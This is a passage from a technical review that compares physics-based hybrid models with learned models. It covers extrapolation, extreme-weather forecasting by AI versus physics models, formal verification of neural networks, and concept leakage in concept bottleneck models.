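Gruver and colleagues may understate what energy conservation can do in long runs. They argue that small errors in the slopes of $\hat H$ can add up to large errors in the energy itself, which is what happens to the puck. But the puck travels a long way. If the slopes are wrong by at most $\delta$ throughout the region, and $z=(q,p)$ is the predicted state, then

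$$|H(z(t))-H(z(0))|\le\delta\,\lVert z(t)-z(0)\rVert ,$$

so the error in the energy can't exceed $\delta$ times the distance from the starting state. A pendulum that swings back and forth never gets far from where it started, which puts a ceiling on the error however long the run. An ordinary network has no such ceiling. In Gruver and colleagues' tests, the energy error grew steadily with time for both kinds of network, so the ceiling didn't help there. It may help in much longer simulations, such as those of molecules, where models without the energy constraint overheated.

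These experiments mostly test prediction further into the future from familiar starting states. The centrifuge test instead requires extrapolating to unfamiliar spinning speeds, and success at one kind of extrapolation doesn't imply success at the other.

### When the equations are wrong

Built-in physics does harm in the example of the pendulum with friction. *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning* (Kuang and Lin, 2024) presents a hybrid designed to make such harm easy to see. Kuang and Lin think a powerful learned component should not be able to hide wrong physics.

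Kuang and Lin's example is a simulated pendulum that a motor pushes back and forth. The physical model replaces $\sin x$, where $x$ is the angle, with $x$ itself, which is accurate only for small swings. Only the damping is unknown. The hybrid is parallel, and they restrict its learned correction so that it can't imitate the physical model. If the motor pushes in a pure wave, the simplified pendulum moves at the same frequency. They build the correction to respond only at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of that frequency. The product of two waves of different frequencies averages to zero over time, so the correction can't reproduce any of the physical model's output. The damping estimate should therefore be the same with or without the correction, and when they checked, it changed by 0.047 per cent.

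The hybrid was fitted separately at two strengths of push, and each version was tested on a new, random sequence of pushes. Prediction error was measured as a percentage of the real motion's size, so a model that always predicted no motion would score 100 per cent.

| Strength of push | Physical model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the approximation roughly holds) | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 (the pendulum swings over the top) | 88.8% | 81.8% |

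The hybrid halved the error at the lower strength but was nearly useless at the higher one. Kuang and Lin "view this failure of approximation as a good thing". Given the research on identifiability, an unrestricted network might have fitted the data closely and hidden the problem, but they did not test one. The guarantee also holds exactly only for pure waves of the chosen strength, and they tested the hybrid on random pushes.

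A visible failure is useful while an engineer is building the model, because it shows that the equations need work, but it is less useful once the machine is running. Kuang and Lin could see the failure at strength 10 because they had data there. An engineer with data only at strength 4 would have thought the model was good and discovered the problem only during operation. Noticing the failure at that point helps only if something else, such as a backup controller, can take over.

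The plain network also failed visibly on the centrifuge, predicting a negative solids content that no operator would have believed. The parallel hybrid's slight upward curve at high speed was wrong too, but it looked reasonable. Built-in structure reduces errors by ruling out absurd answers, but this also removes some of the clearest signs of error.

### Record-breaking weather

The most heavily studied comparison between equations and learned models is in weather forecasting, where the equations recently seemed to do better in an important case. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs HRES, a physics-based model that solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They still depend on physics, because ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, and most AI models start each forecast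 from a state of the atmosphere that a physics-based system has estimated.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They counted a record wherever the weather in 2020 went beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for that place and calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Many of these came from the same events at neighbouring places and times.

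The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather in 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at nearly every lead time (how far ahead a model forecasts). The AI models forecast too few records, and they underestimated record heat by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They attribute HRES's advantage to its equations, which have no such cap.

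The growing error has another possible explanation. These AI models are trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one of them. Suppose the best possible forecast for a given day is a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. Such days average 41.1°C when they pass 40°C, so a perfect forecast of the average, 38°C, looks 3.1°C too cool. When they pass 42°C, it looks 4.7°C too cool. The error grows with the margin above the record even though the forecast is perfect.

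Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and also compared cases chosen by what the models had forecast, where HRES still did better. But the choice of reference data also matters. They scored HRES against its own estimate of the weather and most of the AI models against ERA5. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for all models. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES beat all three when scored against its own estimate. For the strength of wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

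A follow-up by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that HRES tends to win when forecasts are scored only on extremes that occurred, while AI models generally win under scores that also penalise false alarms. The AI models mostly err by missing extremes, and HRES mostly errs by forecasting extremes that don't happen. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same statistical method to adjust all the forecasts and found that AI models, particularly GraphCast and Fuxi, carried the most information about extremes in most settings.

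### Forecasts that give probabilities

A fairer test uses ensembles, which produce many possible forecasts and so give each outcome a probability. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have the same difficulty with records, because they learn from the same historical data. In October 2026, two studies found that AI ensembles did not have this difficulty with heat records.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI ensembles with the European centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. They also included a statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble, which is in effect a parallel hybrid with a few coefficients for each place. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

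| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics with correction | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The physics ensemble underestimated the probability of records, the correction overestimated it, and the AI ensembles were close to right. At 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles' advantage three days ahead shrank to 7 per cent for one and 10 per cent for the other. With ERA5 as the reference, the physics ensemble beat both AI ensembles on records three days ahead.

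Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles and looked further beyond the old records. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores for heat were 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics ensemble's at the record itself, and 55 to 62 per cent better at two local standard deviations beyond it. The larger figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because only 28 cases of heat that extreme occurred and the physics ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often. The AI ensembles therefore gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble's. For cold, the AI ensembles did better than the physics ensemble on the extreme cases that occurred. For wind, only one of the four beat the physics ensemble at every margin and lead time, and one did worse throughout.

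The evidence for record-breaking heat and cold now favours AI ensembles, though it covers a single year, and the evidence for wind is mixed. The claim that AI models generally fail on record-breaking weather is therefore no longer accurate.

No one has yet shown whether hybrids do better than physics-based or purely learned models. The best-known hybrid, NeuralGCM, combines equations for the atmosphere's motion with learned components. Wessel and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it doesn't forecast the temperature two metres above the ground, is available only on a coarse grid, and has no version in operational use. Zhang and Sebastian Engelke, who also worked on the records study, told Physics World (2026) that they are developing AI models, possibly hybrids, to forecast extremes better. A press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) also lists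 hybrid modelling among the remedies. In it, Engelke says physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events, but the ensemble results have since made that view harder to defend.

### Which structure helps, and when

Structure improves extrapolation when it is still true in the new conditions and describes the effect of whatever has changed. Some structure is true everywhere, such as the definition of velocity or the rule that solids entering a centrifuge must come out again. Other structure is an approximation, such as assuming no friction or only small swings, and a model constrained by it will get worse once the machine passes the limits of that approximation. An engineer can often tell the two apart before training by asking what would make each equation false.

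The amount of data also matters. With seven batches, a correction with a few coefficients was safer than a network. AI weather models are trained on about four decades of global weather, and there the advantage of equations is much harder to find. But a temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Cairo, so a model's training data may include similar conditions from elsewhere. Good forecasts of local records therefore don't show that a network can handle conditions unlike any in its data, where the centrifuge network failed.

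Ordinary tests would not have revealed most of these differences. The three centrifuge models looked equally good until Zhai and colleagues held back a whole range of speeds, and in the crystalliser the models with the lowest training errors were not the best on new batches. An engineer who needs a model to extrapolate should therefore test it on whole ranges or whole batches held back from training. These tests cover only conditions that someone has measured, so confidence in predictions beyond them has to come from reasons to believe the equations still apply and the learned part will not distort them.

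## Whether structure makes formal verification easier

Tests on held-out data can reveal errors but can't rule them out. A network verifier tries to rule them out for one property at a time. An engineer gives it a trained network, a range of inputs and a specification of acceptable outputs. The verifier proves that every input in the range gives an acceptable output, finds one that doesn't (a counterexample), or stops without an answer. Built-in structure can make verification much easier or much harder, depending on the kind.

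### Bounds for a two-neuron network

Suppose a network takes a sensor reading $x$ between −2 and 2 and sets a valve to

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The valve is closed until $x=-1$, opens steadily to 2 at $x=1$, and stays there. The specification requires that it never open past 2.1. The valve meets this requirement, but a verifier still has to prove that from the weights.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes ranges through the network. The first neuron's input lies between −1 and 3, so its output lies between 0 and 3. The second neuron's input lies between −3 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The valve setting therefore lies between $0-1=-1$ and $3-0=3$. This range is correct but too loose to prove the specification. Its upper bound combines the first neuron's highest output with a zero from the second, but the first neuron reaches that output at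 $x=2$, where the second neuron outputs 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls this kind of approximation sound but incomplete, meaning that everything it proves is true but it can't prove every true property.

The CROWN family of verifiers, which includes the ∂-CROWN method for PINNs, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and so keeps track of how each neuron depends on $x$. The line $\tfrac34(x+2)$ lies above the first neuron's output across the whole range, and $\alpha(x-1)$ lies below the second's for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. So

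$$f(x)\le\tfrac34(x+2)-\alpha(x-1).$$

With $\alpha=0$ the bound is 3, no better than before. With $\alpha=\tfrac34$ the $x$ cancels and the bound is 2.25. The basic CROWN method chooses slopes by a rule of thumb, while α-CROWN searches for the best ones. In this example, no slope gives a bound below 2.25.

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem at $x=1$, where the second neuron switches on. Below that point, the second neuron returns zero and the first returns at most 2, so $f(x) \le 2$. Above it, both neurons are on, and $f(x)=(x+1)-(x-1)=2$. Both halves satisfy the specification, so the proof is complete. In a large network, a verifier may have to split thousands of times.

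An older exact method gives the whole problem to an optimisation solver. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, describe the encoding. If a neuron's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $h$ satisfies

$$h\ge0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le u\,b,\quad h\le z-l\,(1-b),\quad b\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting the switch $b$ to 1 forces $h=z$, and setting it to 0 forces $h=0$. The solver looks for the switch settings and the input that give the largest output. Because the switches take whole-number values and everything else is linear, this is a mixed-integer linear program. A network with $n$ such neurons has up to $2^n$ combinations of switch settings.

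### What current verifiers can handle

Exact verification is NP-complete for the most common networks and properties, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time. Part of the difficulty is that a network can encode a logical formula. The 2026 verification competition included 100 small networks, each built so that a forbidden output exists only if a particular formula can be made true.

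Many practical verification problems are easier than the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The tools have improved on a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Verifying a property of one of these networks originally took seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems involving these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

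| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel, so most of the network's neurons can vary only slightly. The transformers are tiny, but they multiply and divide learned quantities, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy problems. Manino and colleagues write that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge.

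A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But a tool that declares a network safe doesn't yet have to supply a proof that others can check, so an engineer who relies on that verdict is trusting the tool's code.

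### Monotone networks

Some structure removes the search altogether. If a network is monotone by construction, because its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease, its output over a box of inputs is largest where every input is at its upper limit. A box with 20 inputs has about a million corners, but evaluating that one corner gives the exact maximum, however deep the network is.

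In the bioreactor, an engineer could build the growth-rate network this way if growth follows the Monod law, under which the growth rate never falls as sugar rises. One evaluation at the highest sugar concentration would then give the highest possible growth rate. An engineer who trains an ordinary network instead has to check afterwards that it is monotone. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) does this by solving an optimisation problem to find any violation, so verification again requires a search.

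The Haldane law rises and then falls, so no monotone network can represent it. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, get round this by subtracting one monotone network from another, $f=\Phi_+-\Phi_-$. If the inputs lie between the corners $\underline x$ and $\overline x$, then

$$\Phi_+(\underline x)-\Phi_-(\overline x)\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\;\Phi_+(\overline x)-\Phi_-(\underline x),$$

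so evaluating the network at two opposite corners is enough.

The tightness of these bounds depends on how the function is split between the two networks. The valve network has this form, with one neuron in each part, and the formula gives −1 to 3, as loose as the interval bounds. But the same function can also be written as $\min(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1),\,2)$ minus zero, and that split gives exactly 0 to 2. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore add the width of the bounds to the training loss, so that training favours splits that give tight bounds.

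They also prove that no split can give bounds narrower than the total variation, which is the most the output can rise and fall, added together, as the inputs increase. On the Haldane curve, as sugar increases from zero to the feed concentration, the output rises to its peak and then loses almost half of that height, so the narrowest possible bounds are nearly one and a half times as wide as the true range.

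In tests, training brought the width to within 0.5 per cent of this limit. Computing the bounds was orders of magnitude faster than with CROWN, and on deep networks they were only 5.1 per cent wider than α-CROWN's. Fingerhut and colleagues say their approach does not reduce accuracy, but their networks scored slightly lower than ordinary ones in six of seven comparisons. For a three-layer model of a pendulum, $R^2$ fell from 0.994 to 0.988, which doubles the variation left unexplained. That loss may be acceptable for a controller that someone has to certify.

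### Less to check

Monotonicity is a strong assumption. Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, show that weaker structure also helps. A network with one hidden layer has far fewer distinct behaviours than its switch settings suggest. The valve network's two neurons switch at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, which divides the range into three regions instead of four. With $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the number of regions is at most

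$$\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom nk .$$

With 100 neurons and two inputs, there are at most 5,051 regions, compared with $2^{100}$ switch settings. The network is linear within each region, so a linear program finds the worst case there quickly. Ferlez and Shoukry use this to prove that verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

They prove the same for two-level lattice networks, which take the minimum of the linear functions in each group and return the largest minimum. For example, the valve network is $\max(0,\min(x+1,2))$.

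Verification time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten inputs instead of two, 100 neurons can produce about 19 trillion regions. A lattice network may also need far more neurons than a deep network that computes the same function, because a deep network can fold its input space so that a few neurons produce many linear pieces. The theorem compares networks by size, so it doesn't guarantee that rewriting a given controller as a lattice will make it easier to verify.

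Structure can also simplify a certificate. Bae and colleagues train an observer, a program that estimates a machine's full state from a few measurements. Their certificate is a Lyapunov function $V$ for the difference between two estimates. Proving that the estimates converge requires showing that $V$ shrinks fast enough for every pair of states, a condition that involves the learned dynamics, the learned correction and $V$. A projection layer enforces this condition wherever the gradient of $V$ isn't zero. The remaining check, that the gradient isn't zero when the two states differ, involves only $V$.

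The rest of the problem remains. The observer used at run time is a separate network trained to match the layer's output, so the guarantee includes an error term of $\sqrt{\Delta/(\alpha\varepsilon)}$. Here $\Delta$ combines the worst errors of the learned parts, $\alpha$ is the rate at which $V$ shrinks, and $\varepsilon$ sets how steeply $V$ rises as the states move apart. With the experiments' values of $\alpha=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, a $\Delta$ of 0.01 allows an estimation error of 0.22. Bae and colleagues use a training penalty to encourage a large enough gradient and test their observers in simulation, but the simulations don't prove the gradient condition or a bound on $\Delta$.

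### Power flow

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, which suits mixed-integer solvers. Physical equations are usually nonlinear, and adding them to the verification problem can make it much harder to solve. AC optimal power flow, for example, is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand while keeping every voltage and line current in the grid within its limits. Conventional solvers for it are slow, so Giraud and colleagues trained networks to imitate them. Power is a product of voltage and current, and adding such products makes the mixed-integer encoding quadratic, which the researchers say is often intractable.

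They compared two designs, and the one that satisfies the physical laws more strictly is harder to verify. It predicts generator settings, and a conventional solver then calculates the voltages and currents in the rest of the grid. When the solver converges, supply matches demand exactly everywhere. But the solver works by repeated correction, and a verifier can't pass bounds through it, so the verifier can check only the generators' own limits. The second design predicts the voltage at every bus, or junction, and calculates everything else with explicit formulas. A verifier can check all the limits of this network, but supply and demand match only approximately. On the largest grid, after the new training method, the average mismatch in active power at individual loads was about 15 per cent.

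To make the second design easier to verify, Giraud and colleagues calculated CROWN bounds during training and penalised the worst violation that the bounds allowed. They enclosed each product between flat planes. If the two factors have ranges of width $w_1$ and $w_2$, the gap between the product and the nearest plane can be as large as $w_1w_2/4$, so halving both ranges cuts the maximum gap to a quarter. They therefore penalised violations of the voltage and current limits first and added the generator power limits later, when the ranges had narrowed.

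The table gives the largest violation that the verifier could not rule out when demand at each load is anywhere between 60 and 100 per cent of normal. Voltages and powers are in per-unit values, which are multiples of a reference such as normal voltage.

| Grid | Voltage, before and after | Line flow, before and after | Generator active power, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 68.89 → 0.73 |
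| 118 buses | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 70.98 → 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 171.85 → 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 3,820 → 4.66 |

Line flow on the smallest grid is the only limit in the table that the verifier proved the network never violates. The other figures are upper bounds on the worst possible violation, and they are loose because Giraud and colleagues stopped each search after 100 or 300 seconds.

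The drop from 53.0 to 0.35 is in the upper bound on the voltage violation, and it doesn't show whether the network's true worst case improved. In 5,000 test cases on the 793-bus grid, the largest voltage violation was 0.01 before the new training and 0.05 after it. The true worst case was between 0.01 and 53.0 at first and between 0.05 and 0.35 afterwards, so it may have improved a great deal or become slightly worse. The new network is still more useful to a grid operator, who can plan for a violation of up to 0.35 but not for one of up to 53. Giraud and colleagues consider the bounds on voltage and line flow more important than those on generator settings, because operators can force generator settings back within their limits.

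Verifiers can sometimes handle networks that contain physical equations. The competition also included networks for AC optimal power flow. The power-flow equations include trigonometric functions, which the specification format didn't support, so the designers built the equations into the networks. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems involving these networks. But each problem covered only small changes around one known pattern of demand, a much narrower range than Giraud and colleagues tried to cover.

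### From one prediction to a closed loop

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next state it has to respond to, so errors in a verifier's bounds can accumulate. Suppose a machine follows $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$, its controller sets $u_t=-0.5\,x_t$, and $x$ starts between −1 and 1. The state halves at every step. A verifier that bounds the controller separately computes that $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It then adds the two ranges and gets a next state between −1.5 and 1.5, because adding the ranges doesn't account for the controller pushing down when the state is high. After ten steps, the computed range is 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range has shrunk to about a thousandth of its initial width.

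Linear bounds keep that connection and would be exact here. With a real network, though, each step loosens the bounds a little, and later steps can amplify that looseness.

An engineer can avoid tracking many steps by proving that from every state in a chosen safe set, the next state is also in the set, so the machine never leaves it. Ferlez and Shoukry's method can check this condition for a machine with linear dynamics, because the next state is then linear within each region. In their tests on randomly generated systems, however, none of the sets met the condition, so the tests mainly measured how quickly the method finds a counterexample.

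A Lyapunov function can serve the same purpose for nonlinear machines. One group of competition problems concerns a simulated drone flying in two dimensions. Two tools solved all 80 problems, but no other tool solved more than nine, even though the network has only 275 parameters. The α,β-CROWN developers designed these problems and eliminated trigonometric functions by replacing the drone's equations of motion with a small trained ReLU network. They gave up known physics to make the proof easier. The proof applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the error of that replacement.

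Monotonicity also helps in closed loops. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, use barrier certificates, which are functions that are low on the starting states, high on the unsafe ones and cannot rise past a threshold between those values. The method divides the possible states into small boxes. If the machine and the certificate are both monotone, the certificate's next value is highest for the box's upper corner and its current value is lowest at the lower corner, so comparing these two values covers every state in the box. The method therefore needs measurements only at the corners, whereas earlier methods with guarantees needed a dense grid of samples and a limit on how fast the machine's response can change.

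The whole system doesn't have to be monotone. Alavi and colleagues show that many systems with negative effects, such as populations and gene networks, can be rewritten as monotone parts joined by known connections. Splitting a large system into parts also limits the number of boxes, which grows quickly with the number of variables in each part. But the proof assumes that each part is monotone, which has to be known from the mechanism because no finite set of measurements can establish it.

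### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of the SoftSign activation function, $x/(1+|x|)$, which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at $x=15$ to 0.93749994 at $x=15.000003$. A network that is monotone by construction may therefore not be monotone when it runs, and its largest output may not be at the expected corner.

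The drop is less than a ten-millionth, which is harmless if the proof leaves a margin. The valve's true maximum is 2 and its limit is 2.1, so rounding in two neurons can't break the specification. But errors can build up over many layers, and their size depends on the software and the order in which it adds numbers. Manino and colleagues write that the discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs network verifiers produce.

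The competition organisers have faced the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated a specification only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. From 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions with no tolerance when the organisers run the network with a fixed version of one program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in borderline cases the result still depends on which program and version are used.

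Verifying the program itself would remove the gap, but the tools for this are still weak. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers returned the correct answer in 11 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 3 per cent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Until these tools improve, an engineer who proves a property in real numbers also needs a bound on the rounding error and a safety margin larger than that bound.

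## Whether people can read and correct the structured parts

A proof covers only properties that someone has managed to write down. For everything else, people have to look inside the system, notice what is wrong and fix it. Built-in structure should help, because it gives some parts of the system familiar names. But a designer usually attaches a name to a part by training a network, and the trained value may reflect more than the name suggests, or something else entirely. An operator who reads "pedestrian: 0.9" in a car's log will assume, perhaps wrongly, that the number measures whether a pedestrian is there.

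### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The first part, $g$, takes an input $x$ and predicts a short list of named concepts. The second part, $f$, predicts the answer from that list alone:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c).$$

In one task, the model predicted ten concepts that radiologists assess in a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used them to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can overwrite that concept, and $f$ recalculates the grade. In the other task, the network predicted 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and a single linear layer used these to choose among 200 species.

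The bottleneck model was about as accurate as an ordinary network. On X-rays, its best version had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network. On birds, it misidentified 19.9 per cent of the photographs, compared with the ordinary network's 17.5 per cent. Changes in background also affected it less. When each species appeared against one kind of scenery in training and another in testing, its error rate was 48 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the ordinary network.

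Corrections also worked well. Replacing two of the ten X-ray concepts with their true values cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But no radiologist took part, and the true values came from the dataset's labels. Koh and colleagues say human studies would be needed to show that a doctor and a model do better together than either does alone.

How much a correction helps depends on how the model was trained. An engineer can train $g$ and $f$ separately or jointly, and in joint training, errors in the final answer also reshape the concepts. One model was trained jointly with little weight on concept accuracy. When Koh and colleagues replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, its error rose slightly, so a person who corrected its concepts would have made its answers worse.

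### Concept leakage

This can happen because a concept's value may contain information beyond what its name describes. Researchers call this concept leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained a network to output two probabilities, that a digit was a 4 and that it was a 5. A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two numbers. The true concept values were "no" and "no" for every image, so the second network should have done no better than a coin toss, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

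It could do this because a probability carries more detail than a yes or a no. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 1 does, so the concept network might give the 9 a 0.02 probability of being a 4 and the 1 a probability of 0.001. Both mean "not a 4", but the second network can learn to use the difference. In this experiment, the concept network finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so training the two networks separately doesn't prevent leakage.

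Joint training makes it worse, especially when the concept list is incomplete. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the list named only two of them. If those two have the same sign, they settle the answer. If not, the answer depends entirely on the third. Half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases are undecided in this way, so the chance of ranking a random "yes" above a random "no" is at most

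$$1-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.875 .$$

A network trained on the two true signs scored exactly that. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so its two concept values must also have contained information about the third quantity.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same thing on the knee X-rays when they gave each model one concept instead of ten. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with the same single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, only slightly worse than the 0.42 with all ten. A number labelled "bone spurs" could therefore contain most of what the network had learned about arthritis.

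Leakage misleads anyone who uses the model to learn about the world. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from a concept called "increased tremors". If the predicted tremor value is highly informative, a doctor might conclude that tremors are a strong sign of the disease, when the useful information was something else encoded in that value.

### Designs that leak less

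Rounding each concept to yes or no before $f$ uses it removes the fine detail, but it usually lowers accuracy and may not stop the leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about an image. They also added an unlabelled slot to hold whatever the list had missed, but it didn't reliably pick up the missing concept, and the labelled concepts still leaked information.

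*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a training method that penalizes concept values that contain more information about the image than the answer requires. The table shows the penalty's effect on the bird photographs, with a different training set-up from Koh and colleagues'. The impurity score measures unwanted information in individual concepts.

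| Design | Impurity, without and with penalty | Species accuracy, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts, separate training | 3.77 → 3.58 | 64.4% → 68.9% |
| Probabilities, joint training | 4.69 → 2.01 | 70.8% → 72.7% |
| Concepts predicted one after another | 3.90 → 2.84 | 76.1% → 77.7% |
| Concepts as lists of numbers, trained for correction | 8.74 → 6.15 | 75.9% → 77.8% |

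The penalty reduced leakage and improved accuracy in every row, so reducing leakage doesn't always reduce accuracy. But an ordinary network reached 91.9 per cent accuracy, far above any of these designs. The penalty also doesn't make up for missing concepts. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most informative half of the concepts, the impurity of the jointly trained model rose to 16.29 without the penalty and 13.26 with it. Even 13.26 is nearly three times the impurity of the unpenalised model with the full list of concepts.

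A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as how much more information the predicted concepts contained about the answer than the true concepts did. Three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept values may be accurate, but reading them doesn't show how it reached its answer.

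### Corrections that do harm

Some leakage may be useful. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model with no concept for scales can't recognise reptiles unless that information gets through some other way. On this view, leakage is benign as long as the model stays accurate and corrections still help. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by training the model to answer well when every concept has its true value.

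In practice, though, people rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some can make the result worse. Suppose the arthritis grade is the narrowing score plus the bone-spur score, and both are really 1, so the grade is 2. The model predicts 0 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs, so its grade is right by luck. A doctor who corrects only the narrowing score changes the grade to 3, which is wrong. Correcting both scores brings it back to 2, so a test that corrected every concept at once would miss the problem.

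Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, therefore ask for more. Let $R_S$ be the average error after a person has corrected the concepts in the set $S$. Correcting one more concept, $i$, should never raise it:

$$R_{S\cup\{i\}}\le R_S\qquad\text{for every set } S \text{ and every concept } i .$$

A leaky model can provably come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage while a correction still does arbitrarily large harm. In accompanying experiments, training on fully corrected concepts reduced the harm from full correction but did not reliably prevent harm from partial correction. Adding a penalty for any rise in error along a sequence of corrections made harm from partial correction substantially rarer and smaller, with no loss of accuracy.

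That penalty is a soft constraint, so it doesn't guarantee the inequality. An engineer can check the inequality afterwards with ten concepts, which have 1,024 possible sets. With 112 concepts there are about $5\times10^{33}$ sets, so the engineer can only sample them or test the corrections users are most likely to make.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A leaky concept usually still tracks what it is named after, but in systems that combine a network with logical rules, a concept can mean something else. The network turns an image into concepts, and fixed rules derive the decision from them. The training data often label only the correct decisions, not the concepts.

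Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network could report every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, and the car would still stop whenever it should. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and Teso (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut, where a system reaches high accuracy with concepts that don't have their intended meaning.

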